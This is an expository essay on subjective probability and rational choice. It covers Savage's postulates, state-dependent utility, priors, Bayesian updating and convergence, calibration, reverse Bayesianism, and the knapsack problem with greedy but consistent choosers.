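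The student's choices before and after the exam do not conflict either. Savage stated P2 in terms of preferences "given" an event, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains. After failing, the student ranks his options just as he would earlier have ranked them given that he failed, though this consistency does not show that he is a good learner.

A man who was certain that he was Napoleon could pass the same check if he was unsure about coin tosses. The postulates rule out almost no opinion on any single question. They do rule out certainty about everything, because P6 requires events that the chooser considers improbable but possible, so an omniscient chooser would fail.

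### Where beliefs come from

Gilboa and colleagues think economists went wrong by treating beliefs like tastes. Someone who buys a painting may misjudge how likely it is to be stolen, but she can hardly be wrong about whether she likes it more than another painting.

Gilboa and colleagues do not object when economists require only that people's tastes be consistent. But they argue that economists who require only consistency of beliefs have no account of how people form them and may miss regularities in what people believe.

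Economists usually answer questions about belief by referring to a prior, the probabilities a person starts with, and the later evidence that changes it. But they also describe each state of the world so fully that it includes everything that could matter, even how people obtain their information. Any fact that might help someone choose a sensible prior is then already part of the states. The prior has to represent her opinions before she learned that fact, so the fact can't help her choose it. If she is unsure how much weight to give some kind of evidence, the economist adds every possible weight to the description of the states and asks for her prior over those too. Statisticians and philosophers more often apply probabilities to limited problems, where past experience can guide the choice of a prior, and Gilboa and colleagues do not object to this use.

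Savage's method of finding probabilities from preferences doesn't help with this. Gilboa and colleagues imagine asking Bob whether he would accept a bet on a nuclear war in Asia within five years. Bob has no preference before he thinks about how likely such a war is, and it would be strange if he did. He can use Savage's postulates to see that two of his answers conflict, but not to reach the first answer. They write that the theory does not give a person who wants to follow it "the self-help tools necessary to become Bayesian".

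A defender could reply that logic does not supply premises either. A person can reason validly from the premise that the moon is made of cheese, and nobody thinks this is a defect of logic. Ramsey's "lesser logic" reflects much the same view. The reply is fair, but it gives up the claim that a person who satisfies the axioms therefore has rational beliefs. (Gilboa and colleagues also argue that a rational person need not satisfy the axioms, which is a separate claim.)

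### The surgeon's bets

An observer who saw only the student's choices could not even be sure that he was deluded. A second student might suspect that he is mediocre, but be so crushed to find this out that nothing else would matter to him. He wouldn't care which slip of paper he got either. He would make all the same choices as the first student, though he has a much more sensible view of his own talent.

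The economist Robert Aumann raised a problem of this kind in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) makes the man a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers to find out by watching how he bets.

Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving an operation, but would enjoy everything half as much if she died. A bet that pays $100 if she survives is worth ½ × 100 = 50 to him, and a bet that pays $100 if she dies is worth ½ × 50 = 25. He therefore bets as if her survival were twice as likely as her death. He satisfies all of Savage's postulates, and Savage's method assigns him a probability of ⅔ for her survival. If Mrs Smith relied on that figure, she could agree to the operation because she mistakenly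 believed that her husband put her chance of survival at ⅔.

The same arithmetic works for any probabilities, as in the case of the woman who bet on rain. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the general formula. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be someone's probabilities for the states, and let u be her utility function. Take any other set of probabilities q, all above zero, and let her utility in state i be

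vᵢ = (pᵢ / qᵢ) u.

Then qᵢvᵢ = pᵢu in every state, so each act has the same expected utility as before. If p is (½, ½) and q is (¾, ¼), the new utilities are 2u/3 in the first state and 2u in the second. Each state still contributes u/2, because ¾ × ⅔ and ¼ × 2 both equal ½, so no choice could distinguish the two descriptions.

It follows that an observer could assign the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies the postulates and explain every difference in their choices by their utilities. He cannot even tell which states they consider impossible. If a state never affects a woman's choices, she may give it zero probability, or she may not care what would happen in it. He can safely infer only that she gives a probability above zero to any event that does affect her choices.

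P3 and P4 do rule out some preferences in which a prize's value depends on the state. Suppose Mr Smith would become cautious if his wife died, so that x dollars would be worth √x to him if she dies and x if she lives. He gives her an even chance of surviving. The first of two bets pays if she survives and a spinner with a one-in-five chance of stopping on red does so, which has a probability of 1/10. The second pays if she dies. For a prize of $100 he prefers the first bet, which is worth 10 to him against 5 for the second. For a prize of $9 he prefers the second, which is worth 1.5 against 0.9. This violates P4, because the size of the prize changes which event he would rather bet on. Yet it is not irrational to become cautious after a death, and his choices here are based on a definite belief that his wife has an even chance of surviving.

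Savage answered Aumann as he had answered the question about the swimsuit and the tennis racket, by describing the consequences more fully. Mr Smith either wins $50 and has a living wife or wins $50 and is a widower, and each of these consequences can have a fixed value. But Savage's theory also needs acts that bring the same consequence in every state. One of them gives Mr Smith $50 and a living wife even if the operation kills her. Savage wrote that he was willing to contemplate such acts.

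Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, find the same problem in Savage's omelet example. They prove that for problems with finitely many acts, events and consequences, two consequences that are possible in every state are enough for the theory. This removes most of the miracles, but the theory must still assume that each of them has the same value in every state. Baccelli also objects that if Savage's answer treats every change in value as a change in the consequence, nobody can violate P3 or P4. Yet economists who study insurance find it useful to say that money has a different value to people when they are ill.

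This matters to Mrs Smith, and to anyone who wants to know whether Mr Smith's beliefs are reasonable, but it doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to predict how he will bet, because probability multiplied by utility is enough for that. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences when utility depends on the event, and offer an economic reason for selecting one of them.

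Another of their proposals, which Baccelli favours, is to ask Mr Smith about lotteries that nobody could really sell him. He might compare a 0.3 chance of "$50 and the operation has failed" with a 0.2 chance of "$80 and the operation has succeeded", the rest of each lottery being the same. Because the lottery states the odds, his answers don't depend on his own opinion of the operation, and they show how much money is worth to him in each state. The theorist can then divide this out of his real bets to find his probabilities. The method fails for a husband who would care about nothing if his wife died, and it relies on what Mr Smith says rather than on what he chooses. A theorist who has to rely on his word anyway could just ask him how likely he thinks she is to survive.

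### Rules for a reasonable prior

The student is easy to fault because he says he is certain of his greatness. A ban on certainty about anything that could turn out false would rule this out, but he could comply by assigning a probability of one in a trillion to being mediocre, and he would seem hardly less deluded.

A more promising rule is that beliefs should fit known frequencies and chances. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, someone has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, so she naturally gives heads a probability of one half. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980 that a person who knows the chance of an event, and nothing else that bears on it, should believe in it to exactly that degree. Most students who fail such exams do not become great economists, so the rule seems to count against the student. He will say that he should be compared with unrecognised geniuses,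 who fail exams quite often. Gilboa and colleagues also point out that past frequencies are a poor guide to wars, because wars are not repetitions of one experiment.

When there are no frequencies, a person might use symmetry. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But it can give the same event two different probabilities. Suppose someone knows only that a square has sides of at most 2 cm. If she spreads her belief evenly over the lengths, the chance that the side is under 1 cm is ½. If she spreads it evenly over the areas, which go up to 4 square centimetres, the chance of the same event, an area under 1 square centimetre, is ¼. Gilboa and colleagues find the principle convincing only where there is a physical symmetry, as between the sides of a coin, or where dividing the possibilities ever more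 finely supports equal probabilities, as with red and black on a roulette wheel. They say a Martian who knew nothing about wars on Earth would be irrational to put the probability of a war at 50% rather than admit ignorance.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to combine frequencies and symmetry in an inductive logic, which would fix how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), he considered someone who has made n observations, of which nᵢ were of kind i, when there are k possible kinds. Her probability that the next one will be of kind i is

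(nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where λ is the weight she gives to the initial even split. Suppose she has drawn ten balls from an urn that contains only red and black ones, putting each back, and eight were red. If λ is 2, her probability for red on the next draw is 9/12, or 0.75. If λ is 10, it is 13/20, or 0.65. With λ at zero she simply copies the frequency, 0.8, and as λ grows without limit she stays at one half whatever she sees. Carnap's formula excludes a great many strange opinions about urns, but logic alone doesn't settle the value of λ, and few questions are as tidy as an urn.

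Others would judge beliefs by their results, for example by checking calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. This check is useful, but in a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could pass it by forecasting a 30% chance every morning. It might also fail to detect the student's absurd beliefs, because he expects to fail once he has decided that his examiners are fools, and his forecasts of his own marks may be excellent.

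He would have more trouble with a rule that people should give weight to reliable sources. His professors have examined many students, and he could check their judgments against how those students' careers turned out. But he may already accept that his professors judge other people well and still insist that they are wrong about him. Answering him requires arguing that their record with other students applies to him, which is again a claim about which cases are alike.

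### De Finetti and the objective Bayesians

Bruno de Finetti would have added none of these rules. He wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "probability does not exist", meaning that there are no probabilities in the world apart from people's degrees of belief. A dry day does not show that a forecaster was wrong to give rain a 0.7 chance, but incoherent beliefs can be faulted because they allow a Dutch book. De Finetti thought that any rule stricter than coherence merely presents someone's opinion as a fact about the world, such as the opinion that the faces of a die are equally likely.

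De Finetti also explained why sensible people pay attention to frequencies without any rule that tells them to. Suppose a woman thinks the order of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses doesn't matter, so that heads, heads, tails is as likely as heads, tails, heads. De Finetti proved that if she thinks this about an endless series, her beliefs are the same as if she thought the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads and had a prior over that chance. With most such priors, a long run of heads will make her expect more heads. She needs no extra rule about chances. However, someone who thinks the order does matter has made no mistake in logic.

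De Finetti could have thought the student ridiculous and bet heavily against him, but could not have said that the student broke any rule of rational belief. De Finetti's method of measuring belief by betting prices also has the difficulty that Mr Smith illustrates, and Baccelli notes that the method requires people to be neutral about risk.

Objective Bayesians think this tolerance goes much too far. Suppose a doctor knows that a treatment cures 80% of patients like the one in front of her, and knows nothing else relevant. She can coherently believe that it will almost certainly fail this time. De Finetti could say only that she must have unusual opinions about how this patient resembles the others.

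The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. His method was to choose the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what is known, meaning those with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If someone knows only that a die's average roll is 4.5, rather than the usual 3.5, the method gives a probability of about 0.05 to rolling a one, rising to about 0.35 for a six. Jaynes argued that if she chose any other probabilities with that average, she would be claiming information she doesn't have. The method works well for dice, because everyone agrees on the list of possibilities. For the square, someone must still decide whether to spread belief evenly over lengths or over areas, and de Finetti's followers can reasonably call that decision an opinion.

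Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute, over whether a body of evidence ever permits more than one rational attitude to a claim. Roger White argued in 2005 that it does not, because if the evidence allowed a juror either to believe or to disbelieve that the defendant is guilty, the juror might as well take a pill that gave him one of the two beliefs at random. Permissivists answer that people can reasonably differ in how they balance the hope of believing a truth against the risk of believing a falsehood. A cautious juror and a bold one may then reach different conclusions from the same trial, and neither has to regard their own view as arbitrary. Decision theorists tend to side with the permissivists. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, for example, introduces subjective probability as a measure of belief in events "about which reasonable decision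 makers might disagree".

A permissivist need not accept every coherent prior. Gilboa and colleagues distinguish beliefs that a person can justify by evidence, beliefs that evidence neither justifies nor contradicts, and beliefs that evidence contradicts. They call a belief irrational only if evidence contradicts it. Two economists who expect different rates of inflation next year may both be reasonable by this test. The student would have to explain why his exam results are not evidence against him, and he can offer only his certainty that he is a great economist.

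## Does consistent updating make someone a good learner?

The student who overrates himself revises his beliefs correctly after every exam and never finds out that he is mediocre. He follows Bayes' rule, which takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. If H is a hypothesis and E is some new evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is a person's prior probability for the hypothesis H, P(E | H) is how strongly she would expect the evidence E if H were true, and P(E) is how strongly she expects E overall. The result, P(H | E), is her probability for H given E, which she has before the evidence arrives. Bayesian updating means adopting P(H | E) as her new probability for H once she learns E and nothing else.

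### The case for updating

Bayes' rule follows from coherence at a single time. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.5 chance of clouds tomorrow morning and a 0.4 chance of clouds followed by rain. By the rule, her probability for rain given clouds is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Dawid notes in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that the rule can be derived from called-off bets, which a bookmaker refunds if some condition fails. She can build such a bet from two others. She pays 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if clouds come and then rain, and another 40 cents for a bet that pays 80 cents if there are no clouds. Together, these amount to an 80-cent bet that pays $1 if it rains, with her money back if there are no clouds. If she would pay any other price for this when a bookmaker offers it as a single bet, she puts two different prices on the same bet.

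None of this obliges her to believe in rain to degree 0.8 once the clouds appear. The philosopher David Lewis devised an argument that she should. Suppose she plans to give rain only a 0.6 chance if she sees clouds. A bookmaker who knows this sells her the called-off bet for 80 cents and, for another 10 cents, a second bet that pays 20 cents if there are clouds. If the morning is clear, he refunds the 80 cents and she loses the 10 she paid for the second bet. If it is cloudy, she collects 20 cents on the second bet, and he buys back the bet on rain for 60 cents, which she now considers a fair price. She has paid 90 cents and received 80, so she loses 10 cents in either case.

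The philosopher David Christensen objected that a bookmaker can profit in the same way from a married couple who disagree about the rain, yet nobody thinks the disagreement makes either of them irrational. Perhaps a woman need not agree with her earlier self either. The usual reply is that, on the day she makes her plan, she both thinks 0.8 is the right figure given clouds and intends to believe something else. This seems a fair criticism of her plan, but it doesn't apply to someone who had no plan and simply changes her mind. Savage's postulates also concern preferences at one time. Gilboa and colleagues describe updating as an implicit extra axiom, though they find it almost impossible to fault when the states include everything that could matter.

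### Ten heads in a row

Ida, Desmond and Una are watching a man who will toss a coin 100 times. The first ten tosses all land heads. All three have coherent beliefs and update by Bayes' rule, but they disagree about the next toss.

Ida began by giving every possible sequence of 100 tosses the same probability. Half of the sequences that start with ten heads have heads on the eleventh toss, so she still gives heads a probability of 1/2.

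Desmond believes that the 100 results contain exactly 50 heads and 50 tails in random order, like cards drawn without replacement from a pack of 50 red and 50 black. The first ten results were heads, which leaves 40 heads among the remaining 90. He therefore gives heads on the next result a probability of 40/90, or about 0.44.

Una thinks that the coin has some fixed chance θ of landing heads, and she considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Her probability for n heads in a row is the average of θⁿ over all these values:

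∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1).

She therefore gave ten heads a probability of 1/11 and eleven heads a probability of 1/12. Dividing the second by the first gives her probability of an eleventh head after ten heads, which is 11/12, or about 0.92. In general, after r heads in n tosses, her probability for another head is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Carnap's formula with λ set to 2.

| | Probability of ten heads | Probability of eleven heads | Probability of heads next |
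|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 1/1,024 | 1/2,048 | 1/2 |
| Desmond | about 1/1,685 | about 1/3,792 | 40/90 |
| Una | 1/11 | 1/12 | 11/12 |

In every row, the last figure is the eleven-heads probability divided by the ten-heads probability, as Bayes' rule requires. The three disagree only because they started with different priors, and no amount of checking their arithmetic would bring them together. (Desmond sounds like a gambler who thinks that tails is due, but he has made no mistake in probability, given what he believes about the sequence.)

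Una would be the best learner of the three with an ordinary bent coin, but she would do badly with Desmond's pack of cards. After 50 red cards in a row, she would be almost certain of another, although none was left. She also ignores the order of the results. If the coin landed heads, tails, heads, tails for 100 tosses, she would give heads a probability of 51/102, or one half, even though the pattern makes heads the obvious prediction for the next toss. Ida can't learn from the tosses, so she would still say 1/2 after 99 heads. That might be sensible if she had examined the coin and the man tossing it, but otherwise it would be absurd.

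Flora joins them with a more open mind, and starts by giving each of the other three a one-third probability of being right about the coin. Ten heads were about 93 times as likely under Una's theory as under Ida's, so by the eleventh toss Flora gives Una's theory a probability of about 98%, Ida's about 1% and Desmond's less than 1%. Her probability of heads on that toss is about 0.91. She can learn which theory is best because she gave all three some probability at the start.

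### When opinions converge

A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, as the hypothesis of the student's mediocrity did. Desmond could face a worse problem. After 50 heads, he would be certain that the next toss would land tails. If it landed heads, Bayes' rule would require him to divide by zero, so it would give him no new belief.

The statistician Dennis Lindley called the ban on such certainties Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible they might be mistaken. Evidence can raise even a very small probability. Suppose Ida had given a one-in-a-trillion probability to the coin having two heads. Each head doubles the odds on that hypothesis, so after 40 heads in a row she would think the coin slightly more likely than not to have two heads. But nobody can follow the rule for every possibility. As Dawid points out, a dart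 may hit any exact point on a board, and infinitely many points cannot all have the same positive probability.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people with different priors watch the same results for ever, each is certain that their opinions about the future will merge, provided that neither gives zero probability to an event that the other thinks might happen. Merging is a strong form of agreement, in which the largest gap between their probabilities, over all future events, shrinks towards zero.

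People who update consistently can still take a long time to agree. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and an optimist who expects about 89%. The coin's true chance of heads is 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart, but the probabilities they give to the long-run proportion of heads being below about 64% still differ by 23 points. The largest gap at the start was 99 points. In other simulations, they converge most slowly on coins that almost never land heads, because the optimist initially thought such coins very unlikely.

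If one observer is certain that the chance of heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, their forecasts for the next toss will always differ by 0.45. Even Ida and Una fail to meet the condition of the theorem. Ida is certain that the proportion of heads in an endless series of tosses would settle at exactly one half, while Una gives that a probability of zero because one half is a single point in the range she considers. If the coin is fair, Una's forecasts for the next toss will still approach Ida's, but the two will never agree about the whole endless series of future tosses.

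People can also converge on something false. Suppose two observers both think that the chance of heads is either 0.30 or 0.75, though they may disagree about which is more likely, and the coin is in fact fair. A head followed by a tail has a probability of 0.21 (0.30 × 0.70) if the chance of heads is 0.30, and 0.1875 (0.75 × 0.25) if it is 0.75. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the evidence favours 0.30 by about 289 to 1, so both observers will be nearly certain of 0.30 unless they began heavily committed to 0.75. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove more generally that when the truth is not among the hypotheses a person allows for, her beliefs gather, under certain conditions, around those closest to it.

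Someone who does allow for the truth, by giving some probability to every range of values around the true one, however narrow, will find it if she is tossing a coin or rolling a die. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman 1986) shows that this guarantee disappears when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. In 1963 Freedman had constructed a prior for a die with infinitely many faces. The true probabilities follow a geometric pattern, shrinking by the same proportion from each face to the next, with a parameter of ¼. The prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet a person who starts from it will become certain that the parameter is ¾ after almost any infinite series of rolls.

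Bayesians tended to answer that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman tested one that a practising statistician had recommended for estimating a quantity from repeated measurements when the pattern of errors is unknown. If the errors follow a certain pattern with three peaks, the estimate keeps jumping between two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, however many measurements there are. Taking the average of the measurements would work. The statistician has no warning of the failure, because anyone who uses Bayes' rule in such a problem gives probability one to finding the truth, as Joseph Doob proved in the 1940s. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in complicated problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They suggest that people imagine various results in advance, work out what they would then believe, and change the prior if they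 could not accept the answer.

Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, are less worried. They study estimating the shape of a distribution from a sample. If the prior gives enough weight to distributions very close to the true one, by a stricter measure of closeness than Freedman's, they know of only one example in which the estimate still fails. In that example, by Andrew Barron, the true distribution is an even spread over the numbers from 0 to 1. Half of the prior goes to jagged distributions, each of which cuts that range into tiny pieces and puts all the probability on half of them. Whatever n numbers turn up, some of the jagged distributions cover them all, and these fit the data 2ⁿ times as well as the truth does. The estimate fails only if the truth is exactly the even spread, and Bariletto and Walker argue that a statistician would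 have to know the truth already to construct such a prior. Their argument makes Barron's example less worrying, but Diaconis and Freedman's measurement problem does not meet the stricter condition.

### Expecting to be right

Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent weather forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, her forecast is the average result she expects. So she expects her errors to average out to zero over any endless series of days, provided she picks each day before seeing its weather.

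Suppose that every evening she names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's high is equally likely to be above or below. Over several years, the high is above her figure on 80% of days. A sensible person would start naming higher temperatures. But according to her own prior, each day was like a separate toss of a fair coin, so her past errors are no evidence about tomorrow, and Dawid shows that correcting her forecasts this way would be incoherent. He found this disturbing enough to doubt that coherence is always the right standard. He thought a forecaster should treat her own prior as she would a computer program, and replace it when it performs badly.

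In a published comment, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee good forecasts. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane added that nobody could write down a prior that anticipates every future observation and every new theory of the weather, and that no finite run of errors proves that the forecaster will fail in the long run. Dawid's problem is therefore less serious for real forecasters, who never had a complete prior and so break no commitment when they change their methods. But this also means that they learn partly by means other than updating a prior. Feedback matters to the theorem too. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reports that without feedback, a person who regards the order of a set of events as irrelevant expects to be calibrated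 on them only if she considers them independent.

Dawid had wondered whether some special prior could correct itself in light of its owner's record. Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot explains the difficulty with an imagined case in which it snows exactly when the forecaster gives snow less than a 50% chance, so her forecasts are always much too low or much too high. Belot proves that for any forecasting method, the weather sequences on which it fails are typical in a sense used in topology, even though a Bayesian gives them a total probability of zero. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the Bayesian's certainty that her forecasts won't fail. It is a weaker reason to expect them to fail, because a typical series of coin tosses, in the same sense, has no long-run proportion of heads, and few people expect coins to behave like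 that.

### How fast people learn

A forecaster who will eventually be right may still learn too slowly for her forecasts to be useful. Bossaerts and colleagues argue that Savage's axioms guarantee that a person's choices stay consistent as evidence comes in, but not that she learns quickly. They compare two problems. In one, each of ten securities will pay either $1 or nothing, and in every round each security gives a signal that is right 70% of the time. No method is faster than Bayesian updating for this kind of evidence, and after 30 rounds of it an investor has a good idea of which securities will pay.

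In the other problem, the investor has a sack with a weight limit and a list of ten objects with their values and weights. Each object has a security that pays $1 if the object belongs in the most valuable load. She packs the sack at random, compares the load with the best so far, and adjusts her belief about each object. After 30 attempts her beliefs are still fluctuating, though there are only 82 ways to fill the sack. Bossaerts and colleagues put the chance of finding the best load within 30 attempts at about 5%, and say a 95% chance would take about 400 attempts. If every load is equally likely each time, the correct figures are about 31% and 245 attempts. Their point still holds, because she could have listed all 82 loads and picked the best.

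The example is a slightly unfair test of Bayes' rule. The investor adjusts her beliefs by averaging her past signals. Bossaerts and colleagues defend this by saying that Savage allows any prior, but they do not show that there is a prior that would lead to that formula. The values and weights also already determine the best load, so a perfectly coherent person who knew them would be certain of the answer before packing anything. Whether anyone could be that coherent about larger sacks depends on how much computation it would take. But Bossaerts and colleagues are right that no axiom requires the investor to stop packing at random and make a list. They add that for an animal whose survival depends on adapting fast, learning speed should probably come before consistency.

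### Thinking of something new

Some economists include everything imaginable in each state of the world. As Gilboa and colleagues describe this approach, each state already specifies how accurate every possible rule is, so discovering a general rule is just a matter of updating. Real people consider fewer possibilities. Suppose Nora thinks that a coin is either fair, with probability 0.75, or weighted towards heads, with probability 0.25. After ten heads in a row, it occurs to her that the man tossing it may be a conjuror who can control how it lands. She has seen nothing new since the tenth toss, but she now has a hypothesis that was not one of her original two.

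Never having thought of the conjuror is different from giving the conjuror a probability of zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it will not happen and would bet all her money against it, whereas someone who has never thought of it has no opinion. Bayes' rule can only move probability among the possibilities a person already recognises, so Nora cannot use it to work out what to do.

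Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such cases. They define a state as a list of what each available act would lead to. Two acts and two possible consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Columbus presumably thought about shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, but he could not have considered finding a new continent. People also discover new acts, as when physicists learned to produce a nuclear chain reaction, and new links between acts and consequences. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the bowls were breeding the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. In Karni and Vierø's model, learning of such a link raises the probability of something from zero, which Bayes' rule forbids.

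Their rule is to scale down the probabilities of the old possibilities to make room for the new ones, keeping the ratios between the old ones the same. Before her latest thought, Nora considered a fair coin three times as likely as a weighted one. If she now gives the conjuror a probability of 0.2, she should give the fair coin 0.6 and the weighted coin 0.2. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because if she later learned that the man was no conjuror, Bayes' rule would take her back to 0.75 and 0.25. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms similar in spirit to Savage's P2, together with the assumption that becoming aware of something new does not change how a person ranks lotteries with known odds.

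The rule does not specify how much probability the new hypothesis should get. Nora could give the conjuror one chance in a million or 99 in a hundred and satisfy the rule either way. She may also have good reason to change the old ratios. Suppose she thinks of joke shops instead of a conjuror, and realises for the first time how easily someone could buy a weighted coin. She should now think a weighted coin is more likely, relative to a fair one, than she did before. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson raise an objection of this kind. Schipper adds that it is unclear why anyone should trust the ratios in a prior that has just turned out to be incomplete, especially after an experience that transforms their view of the world.

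Schipper also shows that a small doubt can change the ratios. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a prior that makes two possibilities equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes the first twice as likely as the second. She acts on whichever prior she trusts most. She then becomes aware of something new, and can extend the even prior in ten ways that seem equally good, but the uneven one in only one way. Each extension of the even prior gets 9% of her confidence and the uneven one keeps its 10%, so she switches to it. If she averaged over all the priors instead of acting on just one, weighting each by her confidence in it, the ratio would not change.

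Later models relax some of these assumptions. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out things that a person used to think possible. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who assign a probability to discovering something they cannot yet imagine. In an example of Schipper's, a woman drawing balls from an urn gives red a probability of ½, blue ¼, and some colour she has not yet seen ¼. When she draws a green ball, she can keep her probabilities for red and blue and divide the remaining ¼ between green and colours she still hasn't seen. Experimenters have also begun to test the theory. Schipper reports that he and Ma could not reject the assumption about lotteries in a 2017 experiment. Their subjects only became aware of extra prizes, so the experiment did not test larger discoveries, such as finding a new continent.

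## Does consistency require solving hard problems?

The investor who packed a sack at random could have listed all 82 full loads and picked the best. Most shoppers can't do the same. An American supermarket may stock more than 40,000 products, and nobody compares every basket they could fill. If the axioms required shoppers to find the best basket, no shopper could satisfy them, and consistency would include good problem-solving.

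### The knapsack problem

The investor faced a small case of the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. People face the same problem when they plan a day or divide a budget among things they can't buy in part.

The obvious method is to try every set. Each item is either in the bag or out of it, so n items give 2ⁿ sets. Ten items give 1,024, and sixty give more than a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would take over 36 years for sixty items and longer than the age of the universe for ninety.

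A problem can be easy to solve even when it has a huge number of candidate solutions. A road map may contain billions of routes between two towns, yet a satnav finds the shortest almost at once because it can rule out most of them without checking them. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) make the same point about shopping in *The complexity of the consumer problem*. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its description, such as the square or the cube. Nobody knows such a method for the knapsack problem, which is "NP-hard". This means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems whose answers are easy to check but seem hard to find. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, and the results below rely on assumptions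 of this kind.

This hardness concerns the worst cases. If the weight limit is a small whole number, a person can solve the problem quickly by building a table of the best value for each limit up to that one, adding the items one at a time. When the weights run to dozens of digits, the table becomes too long to be practical. Bossaerts and colleagues accept that people may never meet the worst cases, but add that many of the real-life examples studied so far have been highly complex.

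### A consistent way to pack badly

Greta sells antiques, and her bag holds 10 kg. One morning her shop contains four things she could take to market.

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value ($) | Value per kg ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish (D) | 2 | 8 | 4.00 |
| Painting (P) | 5 | 15 | 3.00 |
| Quilt (Q) | 5 | 15 | 3.00 |
| Xylophone (X) | 10 | 24 | 2.40 |

She uses a greedy rule, going through the items in order of value per kilogram and packing each one that still fits. She packs the dish and then the painting, which leaves no room for the quilt or the xylophone. Her load is worth $23, although the painting and the quilt together would have been worth $30. The problem is hard because she has to take each item whole. If she could cut up the quilt, the greedy rule would give her the best possible load, worth $32, by adding three fifths of the quilt to the dish and the painting.

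Greta's choices are still consistent, provided she always goes through the items in the same order, whichever of them are in the shop that day. We can show this by giving the dish a utility of 8, the painting 4, the quilt 2 and the xylophone 1, and letting the utility of a load be the sum. Each number is larger than all the later ones combined.

Any other load Greta could have carried differs from hers in at least one item. The first such item in her order must be in her load. If it were in the other load, it would fit there alongside the same earlier items that Greta had packed, so it would have fitted in her bag too, and she would have taken it. Its utility is larger than the combined utility of all the items after it, so her load has the higher total. The same proof works for any weight limit and for n items with utilities 2ⁿ⁻¹, …, 4, 2, 1.

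Greta therefore maximises a utility function but earns $7 less than she could. The utilities describe which load she takes and have little to do with its sale price.

Rules like hers are quick even when there are many options. According to Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, in *A million answers to twenty questions*, going through a checklist of desirable properties is nearly equivalent to maximising utility. Twenty yes-or-no properties are enough to tell apart more than a million options. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) describes a related result by Yuval Salant, who modelled choosers as finite automata, which are simple machines with fixed memory. These machines need few resources to choose consistently from a menu and far more to choose in other ways. A diner can choose consistently by reading down the menu and remembering only the best dish so far. Always ordering the second cheapest wine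 is inconsistent and requires remembering two wines at a time.

Greta's consistency is easily broken, though, because a change in an item's weight can change her order. Suppose the dish now comes in a crate that brings its weight to 5 kg. At $1.60 per kilogram it drops to last place, so she packs the painting and the quilt. She could still have carried the dish and the painting. She chose that pair last time, when she could also have carried the painting and the quilt, so she has violated the weak axiom.

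An observer could also expose her inconsistency with an easier question. If a dealer offered her one bag containing the dish and the painting and another containing the painting and the quilt, she would add up the prices and take the second, which conflicts with how she packed her own bag. To stay consistent, she would have to knowingly take the $23 bag over the $30 one.

### A better way that breaks the axioms

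Greta's sister Hedda also works out the greedy load, but she then compares it with the most valuable single item and takes whichever is worth more. With all four items in the shop, the greedy load is worth $23 and the xylophone $24, so she takes the xylophone. The next day someone has bought the dish. The greedy load is now the painting and the quilt, worth $30, so she takes those. She could have carried the xylophone or the painting and quilt on either day, so no ranking explains both choices.

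Given the same stock, Hedda never earns less than Greta, and sometimes she earns far more. Suppose the limit is 100 kg and the shop contains only a 1 kg vase worth $2 and a 100 kg statue worth $100. Greta packs the vase first, cannot add the statue without exceeding the limit, and earns $2, while Hedda packs the statue and earns $100.

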